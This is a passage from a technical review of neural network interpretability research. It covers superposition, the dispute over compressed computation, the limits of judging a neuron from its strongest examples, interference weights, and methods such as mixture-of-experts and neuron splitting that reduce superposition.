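For example, a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix with four bits per weight holds 64 million bits, enough to specify the order of about 3.2 million outputs. This is far smaller than the number of nearly perpendicular directions available in 4,000 dimensions. A longer proof gives a bound of the same order for networks that fail on a fixed fraction of the relevant inputs.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches the bound. When at most two features are active, it computes the ANDs exactly with on the order of √n′ · log n′ neurons, and its layers can be chained without accumulating errors. Each additional active feature beyond two roughly doubles the number of neurons needed.

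The bound doesn't apply to the all-pairs network of Hänni and colleagues, which can compute n²/2 outputs with roughly √n neurons, because its list of outputs is fixed and its parameters don't have to specify which outputs to compute. Shi and colleagues stress that, for the same reason, the bound doesn't limit a network specialised for a single function. The bound is good evidence that the number of parameters limits how many arbitrary features a network can compute, but it doesn't give the maximum for any particular language model.

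### The dispute over compressed computation

These constructions show what suitable weights could do. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons that seemed to learn something similar. It appeared to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. A network that computes the ReLU of 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest has an average loss of 0.0833 per feature (relative to how often features are active), and theirs had a lower loss.

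Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network first placed its inputs along 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, using a matrix E. A residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output, where Eᵀ read them back. The target was x + ReLU(x), so the residual connection was supposed to supply x. But random directions overlap slightly, so it supplied (I − M)x, where M is a matrix of small overlaps. The neurons therefore had to produce

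ReLU(x) + Mx

The extra term is linear and mixes each feature with all the others.

When Bhagat and colleagues removed M, the network did no better than one that ignores half the features. A network trained with M also fell back to that level after further training without it. The advantage over that baseline grew with the size of M, up to a point. Shi and colleagues caution that these curves come from single runs, and the exact mechanism is unknown. Even so, the experiments remove the main evidence that the original network computed in superposition.

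Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later found a version that probably does compute in superposition, described in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection and averaged the fourth power of the errors instead of the square. One error of 2 adds as much to this loss as 16 errors of 1, so the loss heavily penalizes ignoring a feature completely. With squared error, the network still learned half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, as it did with every other exponent above 2 that they tried.

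The resulting code is simple. Each feature turns on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output weights nearly invert the input weights. When the researchers moved one feature's activation values onto the neurons of another feature with a same-sized set, the network's strongest output was always the second feature. They also replaced all the weights with values built from the list of sets and three numbers: one input weight for neurons in a feature's set, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the output. This raised the loss by only 13%, whereas ignoring half the features would give 28 times the trained network's loss.

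The network's outputs are systematically too small, and the researchers can't fully explain the variation in individual weights. The result also depends on the loss, which affects how far it generalizes. Superposition forms under squared error in the ReLU output model and the absolute-value network, which both have a ReLU and a bias on the output to remove interference. This network has neither, which may be why it needed a loss that punishes large errors more heavily.

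### What the strongest examples leave out

Researchers often interpret a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for the language model BERT using four collections of text. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events on particular dates. In novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

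Annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places similar sentences close together and gives each collection its own region of activation space. The sentences farthest out in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to resemble one another.

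This is strong evidence against interpreting a unit from one dataset, but weaker evidence about neurons in general, because the "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, which have little architectural reason to align with features. The ReLU-like neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, which apply a nonlinearity to each neuron separately, are more likely to do so.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested those neurons in Gemma 3 4B by scoring how distinctive each neuron's activating texts are. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse on samples from the whole range of activations. The toy neurons with one primary and several secondary features behaved the same way. A neuron's top examples can therefore show correctly what activates it most strongly but miss most of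 the other things it responds to.

### When single neurons are informative

Individual neurons can still explain a lot about a particular behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They kept about 200 MLP neurons and fixed the others at their average activations. This preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, about as much as circuits of similar size built from sparse autoencoder features did. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they used an MLP layer's outputs, which mix the neurons together, instead of the neurons themselves. Circuits built from those outputs had to be about 100 times larger.

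The few neurons a task needs are not necessarily monosemantic. A neuron that responds to both plural subjects and chemical formulas would appear to respond only to plural subjects in this test, because the test sentences contain no chemistry. The result supports interpreting individual neurons within a narrow task, but the same labels may be wrong for other text.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of models from three families, these copies often accounted for about half of all feature activations, although they were usually a small fraction of the dictionary. Most of the features that reappeared when the researchers trained a new transcoder were also copies. In their smallest dictionary, 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring features matched a neuron.

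Neurons did much worse on specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked whether the text that activated each one most contained the phrase. It did for 76% of the phrases with transcoder features and for almost none with neurons. This fits the earlier finding that "social security" is spread over several neurons in early layers. Single neurons are most informative for common features in later layers and least informative for rare, specific ones.

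### Weights between features that are already known

Even a perfect list of features would leave the problem of interference weights, which are connections between features in two layers that exist only because the features' directions overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), explains that many such connections appear when the effective weight between every pair of features is calculated, because the network's actual weights pass through a space with fewer dimensions than features.

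The ReLU output model is the simplest case. It is trained to reproduce each feature, so the ideal weights would be an identity matrix. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the effective weights are the 10,000 entries of WᵀW. Only the 100 on the diagonal are useful, and the rest are interference weights. A second network trained from a different random start had similar useful weights but unrelated interference weights.

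One could define interference as the difference between a weight and its ideal value, or identify useless weights by removing each one and checking whether the loss rises. Both methods take too much computation for large models, since ten million features have 10¹⁴ possible connections. Ignoring small weights doesn't reliably remove interference, because useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size in a more realistic toy model. Measures that take less computation, such as a connection's average effect, did better at finding the weights that matter most to the loss, though the researchers consider all their results preliminary.

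Interference weights are noise with respect to the training objective, but they still affect what the network does and may contribute to adversarial examples. Olah and colleagues suspect that researchers checking a model's alignment could mostly ignore these weights, but are not fully convinced. The weights are less of a problem when explaining the output for a single input, because only the features active on that input matter.

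### Reducing superposition

Penalising the sum of the hidden activations' absolute values easily removes superposition in the toy models, but the network then drops less important features and its loss rises. The increase could be large for a language model. Elhage and colleagues presume that some of the little-known people such a model has information about come up less than once in a million tokens. Giving each of so many rare features its own neuron would require a much wider network. Those neurons might still not be monosemantic, since neurons still had several meanings in the one-layer transformers that could activate only one neuron at a time.

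Computation, rather than the number of neurons, limits real models. A mixture-of-experts model can have many more neurons for the same computation because it runs only a few of its experts on each input. For example, it need not run neurons specialised for German on French text. Both this design and superposition take advantage of most features being absent from any given input, so Elhage and colleagues expected mixture-of-experts models to use less superposition.

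In toy experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues compared an ordinary network with 100 features and 20 dimensions to mixture-of-experts networks with the same total number of dimensions. Networks with more experts represented fewer features per dimension. The ordinary network had a lower loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08, but the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. In language models, *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are much less polysemantic than those in ordinary models. Shabalin and Piotrowski's phrase test gave a result consistent with this. Neurons in one mixture-of-experts model matched 20% of the phrases, which they attribute to the model's larger number of neurons.

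Another approach spreads the same number of nonzero weights over more neurons. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained eight neurons to detect whether any of eight groups of four inputs was fully active. They then split every neuron in two, divided its inputs between the halves, and removed the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights the same. Accuracy after further training was 78.7% without splitting, 88.7% with random splits, and 99.4% with splits that kept each group of inputs together. A random split helps because two groups collide fully only if all eight of their inputs go to the same neuron. The researchers estimate that doubling the number of neurons makes such collisions 2⁷ = 128 times rarer.

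Splitting also improved small image classifiers, but splits based on estimated features did no better there than random ones. The gains shrank as the networks got wider. Extra neurons also let a network compute more complicated functions, so higher accuracy doesn't by itself show that interference was the problem. Kong and colleagues partly address this by comparing against networks whose new neurons could share inputs, which generally did worse. They haven't tested the method on transformers, and its practical speed depends on how well hardware handles sparse weights. Barez and colleagues describe related methods that train networks with sparse weights or activations from the start.

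Learning a dictionary after training doesn't change the model's performance, but it doesn't remove interference weights either, and a dictionary that rebuilds activations well may still lose information the model needs. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced MLP layers in language models with either a transcoder or the layer's own most active neurons followed by a learned linear correction. The transcoders rebuilt the layers' outputs more accurately, but the neurons preserved the models' predictions better.

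Elhage and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches: reduce superposition slightly during training, then learn a dictionary. If training has found the best amount of superposition, the loss is flat at that point, so a small reduction should barely increase it. It is still unknown how much easier the remaining features would then be to find.
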